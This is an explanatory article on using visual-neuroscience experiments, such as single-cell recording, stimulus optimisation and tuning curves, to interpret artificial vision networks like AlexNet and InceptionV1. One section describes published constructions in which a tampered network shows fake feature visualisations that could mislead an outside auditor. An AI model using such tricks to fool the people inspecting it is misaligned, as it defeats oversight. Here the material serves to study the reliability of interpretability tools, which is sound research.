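# Using Neuroscience Experiments to Interpret Artificial Vision Networks

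## How experiments on visual neurons carry over to artificial networks

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. For networks that classify images, many of its experiments come from visual neuroscience, the study of how eyes and brains process what an animal sees. A neuroscientist shows an animal a series of images, records the activity of single nerve cells and works out which property of the images each cell responds to. An interpretability researcher can put the same images into an artificial network and record its artificial neurons. The engineers who built the early image networks took ideas from research on the visual cortex, so artificial and biological networks resemble each other to some degree. The experiments require only a system with many small parts whose activity changes with the image,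 so they would work even without this resemblance.

### Recording from a single cell

The standard experiment dates from 1958, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the cat's primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cerebral cortex. They anaesthetised the cat, lowered a fine electrode until it picked up the impulses of one cell, and played the impulses over a loudspeaker while they projected shapes into the cat's eye. A burst of impulses meant that something in the shape excited the cell, and they narrowed down what it was by changing the shape. They reported the early results in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959).

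Hubel and Wiesel began with small spots of light and dark because earlier work had shown that cells in the retina respond well to spots, but the cortical cells did not. *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* (Hubel, 1981) describes one unusually stable recording that lasted nine hours, with no results in the first three or four. Then, as they slid a glass slide with a black dot on it into the apparatus, the cell began to fire rapidly. It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the slide cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when that line lay within a narrow range of orientations. Hubel and Wiesel spent months ruling out an optical artefact.

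In further recordings, Hubel and Wiesel found two main types of cell. A simple cell has a receptive field (the part of the image that can change the cell's response) in which straight, parallel boundaries separate zones where light raises the firing rate from zones where light lowers it. A map of these zones is enough to predict the best stimulus. Uniform light over the whole field produces no response because the opposing effects cancel. A line at right angles to the best one also produces no response. A complex cell also responds to a line of one orientation, but the line can fall anywhere in the receptive field. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell receives input from many simple cells that share an orientation and differ slightly in position. This proposal went well beyond what they had recorded. In 1981 Hubel wrote that the exact connections behind orientation preference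 were still unknown, although plausible circuits were easy to think of.

### Convolutional networks and their units

A convolutional network is a program that processes an image in a sequence of layers. The image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Each layer has filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights. The program places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each number in the patch by the weight over it, and adds up the products along with a constant. It replaces the total with zero if it is negative. The result is the activity of one artificial neuron. The program repeats this calculation across the image, and the resulting grid of activities is called a channel. A layer contains many channels, each with its own filter. The next layer applies its filters to this stack of channels in the same way.

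In symbols, the activity of channel $c$ at position $(x, y)$ is

$$r_c(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_c+\sum_{k}\sum_{i,j} w_{c,k}(i,j)\, r_k(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

where $r_k$ is the activity of channel $k$ in the layer below, $i$ and $j$ run over the cells of the filter, $w$ stands for the weights and $b_c$ for the constant. The weights depend on the offset $(i, j)$ and never on the position $(x, y)$. As Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, point out, all the neurons in a channel therefore have the same selectivity and differ only in the part of the image they cover.

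The weights start as random numbers. A training program shows the network labelled photographs and adjusts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the classification error. The designers choose the number and size of the filters, but training determines what each filter detects, so researchers have to find that out by experiment.

AlexNet, the network that established this approach in 2012, has about 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters, most of them weights. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. A variant won that year's ImageNet contest. Its five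 best guesses missed the correct label on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

Receptive fields grow with depth, since each neuron pools the activity of neighbours that have already pooled a patch of their own. A neuron in AlexNet's first layer covers 11 by 11 pixels. Working upwards from the published filter sizes and spacings gives 51 by 51 pixels in the second convolutional layer and 163 by 163 in the fifth, out of an input image of 224 by 224. The features change along with the size. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describe a progression in a similar network from edges in the early layers, through complex textures, to object-like images at the end, and compare it with the progression along the visual pathway of the brain. They add that the intermediate layers do not always allow a meaningful description.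 (Neuroscientists also use "receptive field" for the stimulus a cell responds to most. Here it means only the region.)

Because a channel applies the same filter at every position, interpretability researchers usually count the whole channel as one unit. AlexNet's fifth layer has 43,264 neurons, arranged in 256 channels of 13 by 13 positions, so it has 256 units to explain. Each image produces 169 numbers per unit. Unlike someone recording from a neuron in a cat, the researcher has to choose how to reduce these numbers to one response, for instance by taking the largest, the average or the one at the centre.

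Much of the work on individual units uses a later network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced this 22-layer network in *Going deeper with convolutions*, and it set a new standard in the 2014 ImageNet contest. Its layers contain modules in which filters of several sizes process the same input in parallel. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), it outperforms AlexNet with a twelfth of the parameters. Both networks are far less accurate than current image models, but researchers keep using InceptionV1 because so many others have already studied it, just as geneticists keep using the fruit fly. OpenAI's *Microscope*, an online collection of visualisations of the neurons in several vision networks, calls these networks "model organisms" and gives every unit an address. For example, unit 4c:447 of InceptionV1 is number 447 in the layer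 mixed4c, and researchers regard it as a car detector that combines a wheel detector and a window detector from the layer below.

### Which experiment corresponds to which

Yang and Wang argue that most techniques systems neuroscientists use on biological circuits also work on artificial ones without adaptation. In their view, a trained network is only the starting point, because successful training does not reveal how the network does its task.

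| Experiment on neurons | Counterpart on artificial units | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred-stimulus search | Collect the top natural images, or optimise a synthetic image | Which stimulus excites the unit most |
| Tuning curve | Vary one property of a generated image in small steps | How the response changes with that property |
| Localiser | Compare responses to image categories, such as faces and objects | Which units are selective for a category |
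| Lesion or temporary silencing | Ablation: set the unit's output to zero or to its mean | What the network then gets wrong |
| Population analysis | Analyse the activity of many units together | What a group of units represents jointly |

Barrett and colleagues discuss many of the same topics and argue that neuroscience and the study of artificial networks should borrow methods from each other. One method they describe for studying populations of neurons is representational similarity analysis, in which a researcher measures how similarly a system responds to each pair of images, then compares these measurements between two systems. Since the comparison needs only the responses, one system can be a brain and the other a network. They also report work by Yamins and colleagues, who used the activity of a convolutional network to predict neural recordings from monkeys. The network's intermediate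 layers best predicted activity in V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway, and its top layers best predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage. This is decent evidence that the network and the visual pathway resemble each other. Barrett and colleagues still list large differences in mechanism, including that artificial neurons don't produce spikes and that the usual training algorithm is not biologically plausible, and they leave open whether brains and networks use similar representations at all.

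In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that interpretability researchers should borrow the conceptual framework of neuroscience as well as its methods. The framework, David Marr's, separates three levels of explanation. For a cash register, the computational level describes what it does, which is add. The algorithmic level describes how it adds, for example in decimal digits with carrying. The implementation level describes the gears or circuits that carry out the steps. A finding that certain units respond to curves belongs to the implementation level and leaves the other two largely unexplained. The researchers also pass on a warning from their own field that the activity of individual neurons is often not enough to understand how a system computes.

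### What becomes easier

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, listed the practical advantages of artificial networks in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Olah disclaims any real knowledge of neuroscience, so the list is best read as an account of what is convenient about networks, and it is hard to dispute as such.

Recording is the experiment that carries over most clearly. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from one cell for nine hours. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of photographs, without noise or fatigue, and return to the same unchanged neurons years later. A biologist will never record from a cell found in a colleague's animal, but anyone can download the same copy of InceptionV1 and study the neurons that other researchers have described.

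Artificial networks also have fewer units to study. Olah puts human primary visual cortex at about 150 million neurons and the early layers of InceptionV1, generously defined, at about 1,000, few enough for a small team to look at them all. Part of that gap arises because neurons are counted individually in the brain but by channel in the network. This is fair because the neurons in a channel are exact copies of each other, while no two cortical cells are.

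Researchers can also read the weight of every connection in an artificial network. Neuroscientists put great effort into mapping which neurons connect to which, and even a complete map would not give the strength of each connection or show whether it excites or inhibits. In a network, researchers can also calculate exact gradients. A gradient gives how much a small change in each of the 150,528 numbers in an AlexNet input would raise or lower a unit's response. By following the gradient, a researcher can start from random noise and build up an image that strongly excites the unit. Laboratories studying living neurons have had to search without gradients, for example with genetic algorithms, which breed new stimuli from the ones that worked best so far.

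Olah values building images from noise mostly as a way to separate cause from correlation. A unit that fires at photographs of dogs might be responding to the whole head, an ear, the fur, or something in the background that often appears with dogs. In an image built from noise, whatever appears is there because it raised the unit's response. According to the essay, the picture can also reflect regularisation, the extra constraints researchers impose to keep such images legible.

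Interventions are also easier in artificial networks. Neuroscientists can briefly silence chosen neurons with optogenetics, which uses light to control them, but silencing a unit in an artificial network takes only a line of code. Olah cites work in which Bau and colleagues removed trees and windows from computer-generated pictures by silencing units in the network that generated them. He also cites work in which Hilton and colleagues made a game-playing network unable to see one type of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Olah counts it as a further benefit that these experiments don't harm animals.

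### What the experimenter still has to decide

Barrett and colleagues observed in 2018 that artificial networks remained hard to explain even though researchers could measure everything in them. They concluded that better experimental tools are necessary for understanding a neural system but not sufficient. Similarly, as He and colleagues note, a full map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain its behaviour. Jonas and Kording's 2017 attempt to understand a microprocessor with the methods of neuroscience points to the same conclusion.

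Experiments on artificial networks still depend on the stimuli the experimenter chooses. Hubel and Wiesel tried spots because spots had worked in the retina, and they discovered by accident that cells in the visual cortex responded to lines. Testing a network on a million photographs reduces the need for such luck, but the results still depend on which photographs are in the dataset. ImageNet contains around a hundred breeds of dog, so the top images for a unit that responds to a texture common in fur may well all be dogs. The problem is worse for tuning curves because the experimenter has to choose which property to vary before measuring anything, and the lack of noise in an artificial network doesn't make up for choosing the wrong one.

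Experimenters also name what they find, and a name can assume a theory that the measurements do not establish. Hubel and Wiesel found cells that respond to a line of limited length and respond less when the line is longer. They called these cells "hypercomplex", believing that they formed the next stage after complex cells. The measurements were sound, but other researchers later found the same effect of length in cells that were otherwise simple, and by 1981 Hubel considered the name awkward. Researchers can make the same mistake with artificial networks. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* acknowledges that nobody knows the range of functions a neuron might perform, so a researcher cannot simply list the candidates and test between them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) were at first confused by a family of InceptionV1 units that respond to fine detail on one side of the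 receptive field and smooth areas on the other. They eventually interpreted these units as a way to find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. A single name may not fit when a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features, or when the network spreads one feature over many units, which researchers call superposition.

It is therefore unclear whether these methods lead to correct accounts of the features that units respond to, or only to plausible ones. The accounts depend heavily on the choice of stimuli and words, and neuroscientists have decades of practice with both, so their training may make them better at reaching a correct account. Their advice has changed the work at least once. Olah and colleagues say that Brian Wandell pressed them in 2019 over their failure to use tuning curves, and that his criticism made their research much stronger.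 In a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference, Olah asked the audience to help explain AI models, by then mainly language models. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), one attendee's account of the meeting, describes a cool reception and suggests that the scientists who most wanted to study intelligent systems had already left for AI research. Olah's appeal assumed that a neuroscientist's training would be useful, but neither the keynote nor the acknowledgement to Wandell included a comparison of neuroscientists with anyone else on the same units.

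## Searching for the image that excites a unit most

Hubel and Wiesel looked for a cell's best stimulus by hand, one shape at a time. With an artificial unit, a researcher can run a large photograph collection through the network and keep the photographs that excite the unit most. Alternatively, a program can change an image step by step to increase the unit's response, a method called stimulus optimisation. Machine-learning researchers also call this activation maximisation, and the finished image a feature visualisation. Erhan and colleagues introduced the technique for artificial networks in 2009, and neuroscientists now use versions of it on mice, monkeys and people.

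### Following the gradient

Let $f(x)$ be the unit's response to an image $x$, for instance the average activity of a channel over all its positions. The program looks for

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\;\big[f(x)-\lambda R(x)\big]$$

Here $R(x)$ is a penalty that is high for images unlike any photograph, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The program starts from random noise. It calculates the gradient and moves every pixel value a little way in the direction that raises the total:

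$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla_x\big[f(x_t)-\lambda R(x_t)\big]$$

The step size is $\eta$, and the program repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Most versions limit the image's overall contrast, because extra contrast raises the response to almost any pattern that excites the unit without revealing anything new about the pattern.

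### Why the raw result looks like noise

With $\lambda$ at zero, the ascent usually ends in fine coloured speckle. The unit responds to the speckle more strongly than to any photograph, but a person sees nothing recognisable in it. In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for models of biological neurons, and it plausibly applies to the units of an image classifier too.

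Photographs vary a lot in their broad patterns of light and dark, but very little in patterns at the scale of single pixels. If a unit's response is a weighted sum of an image's pixels, $w^\top x$, its weights on fine patterns hardly affect its response to photographs, so training on photographs does little to correct them. But the image of fixed contrast that excites the unit most is proportional to $w$, so it contains every fine pattern in proportion to its weight.

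Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on a broad pattern and 3 on a fine one, and that photographs vary with a standard deviation of 1 along the broad pattern and 0.01 along the fine one. The fine pattern then accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance in the unit's response to photographs, but 90% of the energy in the optimised image. A researcher who saw only that image would describe the unit as a detector of the fine pattern, even though that pattern barely affects its response to photographs.

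Researchers have several ways to keep the fine patterns out. Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, often with a slight rotation or change of scale. A checkerboard with squares one pixel wide turns into its own negative when it moves by one pixel, so the gains from successive steps cancel, while a broad curve barely changes and keeps growing. A frequency penalty can also be used, for example by setting $R(x)$ to the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which is large for speckle and small for smooth shading. Researchers can also represent the image as a sum of waves, the Fourier representation, and let the coarse waves change faster than the fine ones.

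The strongest constraint is an image generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. The program searches over codes $z$ for the highest $f(G(z))$, where $G$ is the generator, so it can only find pictures that the generator can produce. All of these constraints make the result easier to interpret but can also distort it. For example, if a unit detects mesh, a penalty on fine detail will weaken the mesh in its picture.

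### Searching without gradients

An experimenter recording from a living neuron has no gradient to follow and must choose each new image using only the neuron's impulse counts. In *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, Tsai and Cox (2015) tested such searches on artificial networks. They ignored the networks' gradients so that any method that worked could be used unchanged on biological neurons. Their search algorithm, CMA-ES, samples a batch of images at random around its current best guess, measures the responses, and then shifts and reshapes the sampling region towards the images that produced the strongest responses. They held image contrast constant and repeated each search from different random starts, because no search method is guaranteed to find the highest peak of an irregular function.

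Tsai and Cox allowed 100 presentations per pixel. For a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, that comes to a million presentations. A monkey that sees four images a second would need about 69 hours to view them all.

Searching over codes that a generator turns into pictures, instead of over pixels, makes the experiment short enough for an animal. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues introduced this approach in 2019 and used it to produce images that strongly excited neurons in the monkey's primary visual cortex and inferior temporal cortex. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) published the software and tested it systematically. Their generator draws a picture from a code of 4,096 numbers. The software starts with 20 random codes, draws the pictures, shows them and records one score for each, which is the firing rate of a neuron or the activity of an artificial unit. A genetic algorithm then produces the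 next 20 codes by combining numbers from high-scoring codes and altering some at random. After 500 rounds the software has shown 10,000 images, which takes about 42 minutes at four a second. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* uses different settings, with 50 codes per round, of which the best five are carried forward and the other 45 are recombined.

Nobody can check whether the search missed a much better image for a living neuron. Xiao and Kreiman therefore ran the search method, XDream, on units of artificial networks and compared the results with the units' responses to all 1,431,167 photographs in their copy of ImageNet. For example, they tested the goldfish output unit of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The best of 10,000 random photographs gave an activation of 30.67, and the best photograph in the whole collection, a goldfish, gave 40.55. XDream's image gave 72.42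 after 10,000 presentations.

They repeated the comparison on 100 units in each of four layers, first in CaffeNet and then in five newer networks and one trained on scenes. XDream's images scored significantly higher than the best photograph in ImageNet in every layer except the earliest ones tested in Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. In those two layers, they did not clearly beat the best of 10,000 random photographs. XDream's success in the other networks is good evidence that the method is general, because its generator was built from CaffeNet alone. Testing more photographs helped little, since the best response grew only with roughly the logarithm of their number. In the late layers, photographs from ten categories did worse than the same number drawn from all of ImageNet, which matters because many experiments on animals have used only a handful of categories.

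Neurons are also noisy. Xiao and Kreiman imitated this by replacing each activation with a random number of impulses, about 20 for a good stimulus. The genetic algorithm still beat random photographs in four of the five layers tested, all but CaffeNet's output layer. Without noise, a method that estimates the gradient from small trial changes had done better than the genetic algorithm in the late layers, but with noise it often failed completely. This is a good reason to use genetic algorithms on neurons, but not to prefer them on artificial units, where exact gradients are available.

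### Preferred images for living neurons

Researchers have also brought these methods back to biology using digital twins, which are networks fitted to the responses of recorded neurons. A twin has gradients like any ordinary network, so a researcher can optimise an image on the twin and then show it to the animal.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, searched for these images in mice. On the first day they recorded more than 2,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of each of five mice while the mice viewed about 5,000 natural images. Overnight they trained a small convolutional network to predict the responses, then used gradient ascent to make the image that the network predicted would most excite each of 150 neurons per mouse. On the following days they showed the mice these images and recorded the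 same neurons. Standard models of this part of the cortex predict that the best stimulus is a Gabor patch, a few blurred parallel stripes that fade out at the edges. Many of the optimised images had sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes instead.

In one mouse, Walker and colleagues compared each neuron's optimised image with the best Gabor patch for that neuron. The optimised image drew the stronger response in 131 of 150 neurons, and the difference was statistically significant in 93 of them. Only two neurons responded significantly more to the Gabor patch. The researchers also searched 5,000 new photographs for each neuron's best patch of the same size, position and contrast. The optimised image drew a stronger response than this patch in 114 neurons, significantly so in 52, while 11 neurons responded significantly more to the photographic patch. For these neurons, the evidence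 that optimised images are more exciting than Gabor patches is therefore strong, but their advantage over well-chosen photographic patches is smaller. The photographic patches also closely resembled the optimised images, which suggests that the optimisation had found features the neurons really respond to.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, ran a similar experiment on area V4 in monkeys. Their images raised the activity of chosen recording sites above natural levels. The researchers could also control several sites independently, even where the receptive fields overlapped, though they describe the control as imperfect.

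In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) applied the technique to people, using functional MRI. This measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. Shinkle and Lescroart passed film frames through Inception V3, an image classifier, and reduced the activity of its layers to about 78,000 numbers per frame. They used linear regression to predict each voxel's response from these numbers. By treating the regression weights as one more layer of the network, they could optimise an image for a voxel or a whole brain region just as they would for an artificial unit. They used random shifts and a Fourier representation to suppress noise.

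The images for face-selective regions contained eyes and mouths, and those for scene-selective regions looked like streets and buildings. Two people then viewed images made for five regions. Four of the five regions responded most to their own images, but the differences were significant in three regions for one person and in one for the other. Images based on the average of four people also worked on four new people, with significant differences in three regions. The experiment supports the method for areas whose preferences neuroscientists already knew. It is weaker evidence for the new body-selective patch that the images suggested, which Shinkle and Lescroart say needs an experiment.

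*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) searches over compressed descriptions of images, and a generator draws the picture only at the end. A high score for the description does not guarantee a high score for the picture, so the finished pictures were scored with a second model of the same brain that was not used in the search. This check would also be useful on artificial units.

### How the generator and the model change the answer

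Two 2026 studies from Harvard's Kempner Institute examined how much a preferred image depends on the tools that produced it. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran two searches at once on the same recording site in a monkey's visual cortex. One search used XDream's generator, DeePSim, which tends to draw textures without whole objects, and the other used BigGAN, which draws nearly photographic objects. They counted a search as successful if it significantly raised the firing rate.

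| Area of the visual pathway | Searches that succeeded with DeePSim (textures) | Searches that succeeded with BigGAN (objects) |
|---|---|---|
| V1, the primary visual cortex | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4, a middle stage | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT, the posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The V1 neurons on which BigGAN failed did have a preferred image, which DeePSim found every time but BigGAN could not draw. In PIT, the two generators often reached similar firing rates with pictures that looked quite different. At one site, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature standing on grass. A researcher with only BigGAN might well have reported a cell for birds. In *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons "Want"*, an article for the institute, John (2026) quotes Wang's warning that labels such as "cat neuron"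 or "face neuron" can be useful but "can also be a trap".

Wang and Ponce ran the same paired searches on the units of convolutional networks. DeePSim produced higher activations than BigGAN in every layer, including the final layer, whose units represent object categories. The gap was smaller in the deepest layers but, unlike in PIT, it did not close. So in these networks, the more realistic image is likely to excite a unit less. The two generators differ in architecture and training as well as in the images they produce, and Wang and Ponce did not separate the effects of these differences.

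The other study concerns the model used to optimise the image. According to the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), hundreds of models predict the responses of visual neurons equally well. The researchers used each model to generate a series of images instead of only a single best one. The series should move a neuron through 11 firing rates, some far beyond its usual range. They then showed the images to monkeys.

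*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the project, describes the method in detail. The researchers fitted two models to the responses of sites in face-selective cortex to 800 photographs. One used a standard ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and the other used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause mistakes. The two models predicted many sites' responses to new photographs almost equally well. The researchers then altered each of ten photographs in 11 graded steps, following the gradient of each model. In the first monkey, the correlation between intended and measured responses averaged 0.86 for the adversarially trained model and 0.47 for the standard one. In the second monkey, the averages were 0.71 and 0.31.

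These averages come from only five sites per monkey, but the pattern has held up in a larger sample. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports on five monkeys and ten underlying networks, and again the adversarially trained networks controlled the neurons best. Their images changed the shapes in the photograph, while the other networks mostly changed textures. Wang and colleagues found that the models that fail at control add fine detail that has little effect on the neurons, as expected from the argument about weights on fine patterns. Some of these models could still predict which images from other models would work. A high predictive score on photographs is therefore weak evidence that a digital twin's preferred images will excite the real neuron, which can only be confirmed by showing it the images.

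### A second preference that the best image leaves out

Even a perfect search on the unit itself can mislead. Suppose an image contains an amount $a$ of one pattern and $b$ of another, neither of them negative, and that the unit computes

$$f(a,b)=\max(3a,\;2.9b),\qquad a^2+b^2=1$$

The condition on the right fixes the contrast. The unit responds almost equally to both patterns, with a response of 3 to pure $a$ and 2.9 to pure $b$. But its only best stimulus is pure $a$, which contains no $b$. The top natural images may not reveal $b$ either. Any photograph with $a$ above about 0.97 outranks every photograph of $b$, so in a large collection the top nine images can easily all show $a$.

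If the program follows the gradient, what it finds depends on where it starts. With $a=\cos\theta$ and $b=\sin\theta$, the response falls from 3 at $\theta=0°$ to about 2.09 at 46°, then rises to 2.9 at 90°. A search that starts below 46° ends at pure $a$, and one that starts above it ends at pure $b$. Two random starts miss one of the patterns half the time, while a set of ten misses $b$ about once in 800 sets. The researcher has to keep all the results, because keeping only the highest one discards $b$.

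Random starts work less well when one peak is much harder to reach than another. A common remedy is to optimise several images together and subtract a penalty for similarity:

$$\sum_i f(x_i)-\mu\sum_{i<j} x_i^\top x_j$$

For two images in the example, a pair of pure $a$ scores $6-\mu$, while one of each scores 5.9, so the mixed pair wins when $\mu$ exceeds 0.1. For a unit that computes only $3a$, the mixed pair wins only when $\mu$ exceeds 3. Any $\mu$ between 0.1 and 3 therefore distinguishes the two units, but a larger $\mu$ would favor a mixed pair even for a unit with a single preference. Researchers should therefore check the activation of every image in the set. The images also still need different starting points, because the penalty does not move a search past the dip at 46°.

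Another way, suggested by Tsai and Cox, is to move away from the best stimulus in steps of 18° and find the strongest response at each distance. For the example unit, the response falls to about 2.35 at 54° and then recovers to 2.9 at 90°. For the unit that computes only $3a$, it falls to zero. They also search for the weakest response at each distance, to find the changes that reduce the unit's response most. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) uses a digital twin to measure which changes leave the responses of real neurons intact.

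Real units show signs of several peaks. When Xiao and Kreiman ran XDream from ten different starts, the final activations typically varied by less than 10%, but the images differed in detail. They then blended pairs of codes from separate searches. In the two late layers of CaffeNet that they tested, the image from the halfway blend excited the unit less than the image from either search, much like the dip in the example. But Walker and colleagues kept arriving at the same image from different starts, so the mouse neurons they selected may have had only one peak each.

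Two images can look different and still excite a cell through the same feature. In Wang and Ponce's experiment, the brown surface and the bird share a curved edge, which forms the bird's neck. They conclude that cells in PIT respond to local features like this one, which can occur in many objects, rather than to several unrelated things. Their measurements give some support for this conclusion but are not decisive. Maps of the image regions that mattered to a site had a median correlation of 0.13 between the two generators, compared with almost zero for different sites. The overall similarity of the two images was 0.414 for the same site and 0.397 for different sites.

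### The case against trusting the images

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first released in 2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that feature visualisations are unreliable in a more basic way. They first built networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with how the networks process photographs.

One of their constructions starts with an InceptionV1 unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. They add a small classifier $E$, whose output is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. This is an easy distinction, since an optimised image starts as noise and never comes to look like a photograph. Three further units combine the signals:

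$$B=\max(0,\,D-kE),\quad C=\max\big(0,\,F-k(1-E)\big),\quad A=B+C$$

The constant $k$ is very large. For a photograph, $B$ is zero and $A$ equals $F$, so $A$ responds to feathers. During stimulus optimisation, $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$, so the visualisation shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues applied this to the whole final layer and could swap its visualisations at will or turn them into the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

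Their other construction needs no classifier. It relies on optimised images exciting units far more than photographs do. They added filters to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive up to the highest activation any photograph produces and take over above it. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change. Both constructions require someone to tamper with the network, so they matter mainly if an outside auditor relies on visualisations to inspect a company's model. Geirhos and colleagues concede that this may rarely happen and present the circuits as a proof of concept.

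Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1, which is more relevant to ordinary research. They made visualisations for the output units, whose categories are known, and compared the activity these caused in earlier layers with the activity caused by photographs of the same category. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only after that. In the middle of the network, an aeroplane visualisation and a photograph of an aeroplane therefore caused activity about as different as photographs of an aeroplane and a pizza would. The researchers conclude that visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

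That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the test supports. The comparison counts every unit in a layer equally, including units that contribute little to the category, and many of these will respond differently to photographs than to a synthetic image without a natural background or natural colours. Still, middle layers should respond to parts such as wings, so a visualisation that showed the same wings should have produced some similarity there. The test covers only output units, so it doesn't show how well the images represent units in the middle of a network.

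Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on what anyone could infer from even a perfect visualisation. Suppose a researcher knows the images that give a unit's highest and lowest responses, along with both values, and wants to predict the response to a new image. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. If the unit could be any function that a neural network computes, no other way of using the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error. For each unit there is another with the same two extreme images and the same two values, and a rule that predicts one of them well predicts the other badly. No rule can even guarantee a correct answer on whether the response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Assuming that the function is monotonic or convex does not help. A better guarantee requires very strong assumptions, for instance that the function is a straight line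 in a single variable.

For example, the units $\max(3a, 2.9b)$ and $3a$ have the same best image and the same maximum, but the first responds to pure $b$ with 2.9 and the second with 0. Knowing each unit's lowest response as well would distinguish these two, but the theorem shows that other pairs would remain indistinguishable.

Defenders of feature visualisation had already accepted part of this. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, whose 2017 method Geirhos and colleagues tested, wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Olah's group recommends looking at photographs from the dataset alongside the synthetic image. This would expose the feather circuit, because the top natural images for unit $A$ would all show feathers and clearly not match the doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues agree with the recommendation but cite work by Nanfack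 and colleagues showing that someone with access to the network can manipulate the top natural images too.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. It proves that every unit has a misleading twin, but it doesn't show how often training produces one. Experiments are needed to measure how much the images help in practice, including forced-choice tasks in which people use them to predict a unit's responses. The two sides are closer on practical advice than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploring a network but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. Xiao and Kreiman similarly treat a neuron's preferred image as a source of hypotheses, which then have to be tested with experiments that separate the features the neuron responds to from changes that don't affect it.

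## Measuring how a unit's response changes along one dimension

The image that excites a unit most shows only the peak of its response. To see how the response falls away from the peak, neuroscientists change one property of the stimulus in small steps and plot the response against that property. They call the plot a tuning curve.

### From five measurements to a width

The experimenter chooses a property, makes images that differ only in that property, and records the response to each. Suppose they tilt a line in steps of 20° and get these responses:

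| Orientation | −40° | −20° | 0° | 20° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 1 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 1 |

The unit responds most strongly at 0°. A common measure of how sharply it is tuned is the full width at half height, the range of orientations where the response is more than half its maximum. Half the maximum here is 5. Between 20° and 40° the response drops from 6 to 1, so a straight line between the two points crosses 5 at 24°. The curve is symmetrical, so the width is about 48°.

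Researchers often fit a smooth curve to all the points instead, usually a bell-shaped one:

$$r(\theta)=A\exp\left(-\frac{(\theta-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the preferred orientation and the width is about $2.35\sigma$. The best fit to the five responses has a width of about 45°. If the unit responds to a blank image with a value of 1, half height lies midway between 1 and 10, and the straight-line method gives 44°. Widths from different experiments are therefore comparable only if the researchers handled the baseline in the same way and used the same fitting method. None of these calculations can detect a dip or a spike between the orientations tested.

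The experimenter then repeats the sweep at other positions, sizes and contrasts. Suppose the unit's weighted inputs add up to 3, 8, 12, 8 and 3 for the five lines, and the unit subtracts 2 and replaces negative results with zero, which produces the responses in the table. Halving the contrast halves the sums, so the responses become 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0. The preferred orientation is still 0°, but the width is now 40°, so a description of the unit that includes its width holds at only one of the two contrasts.

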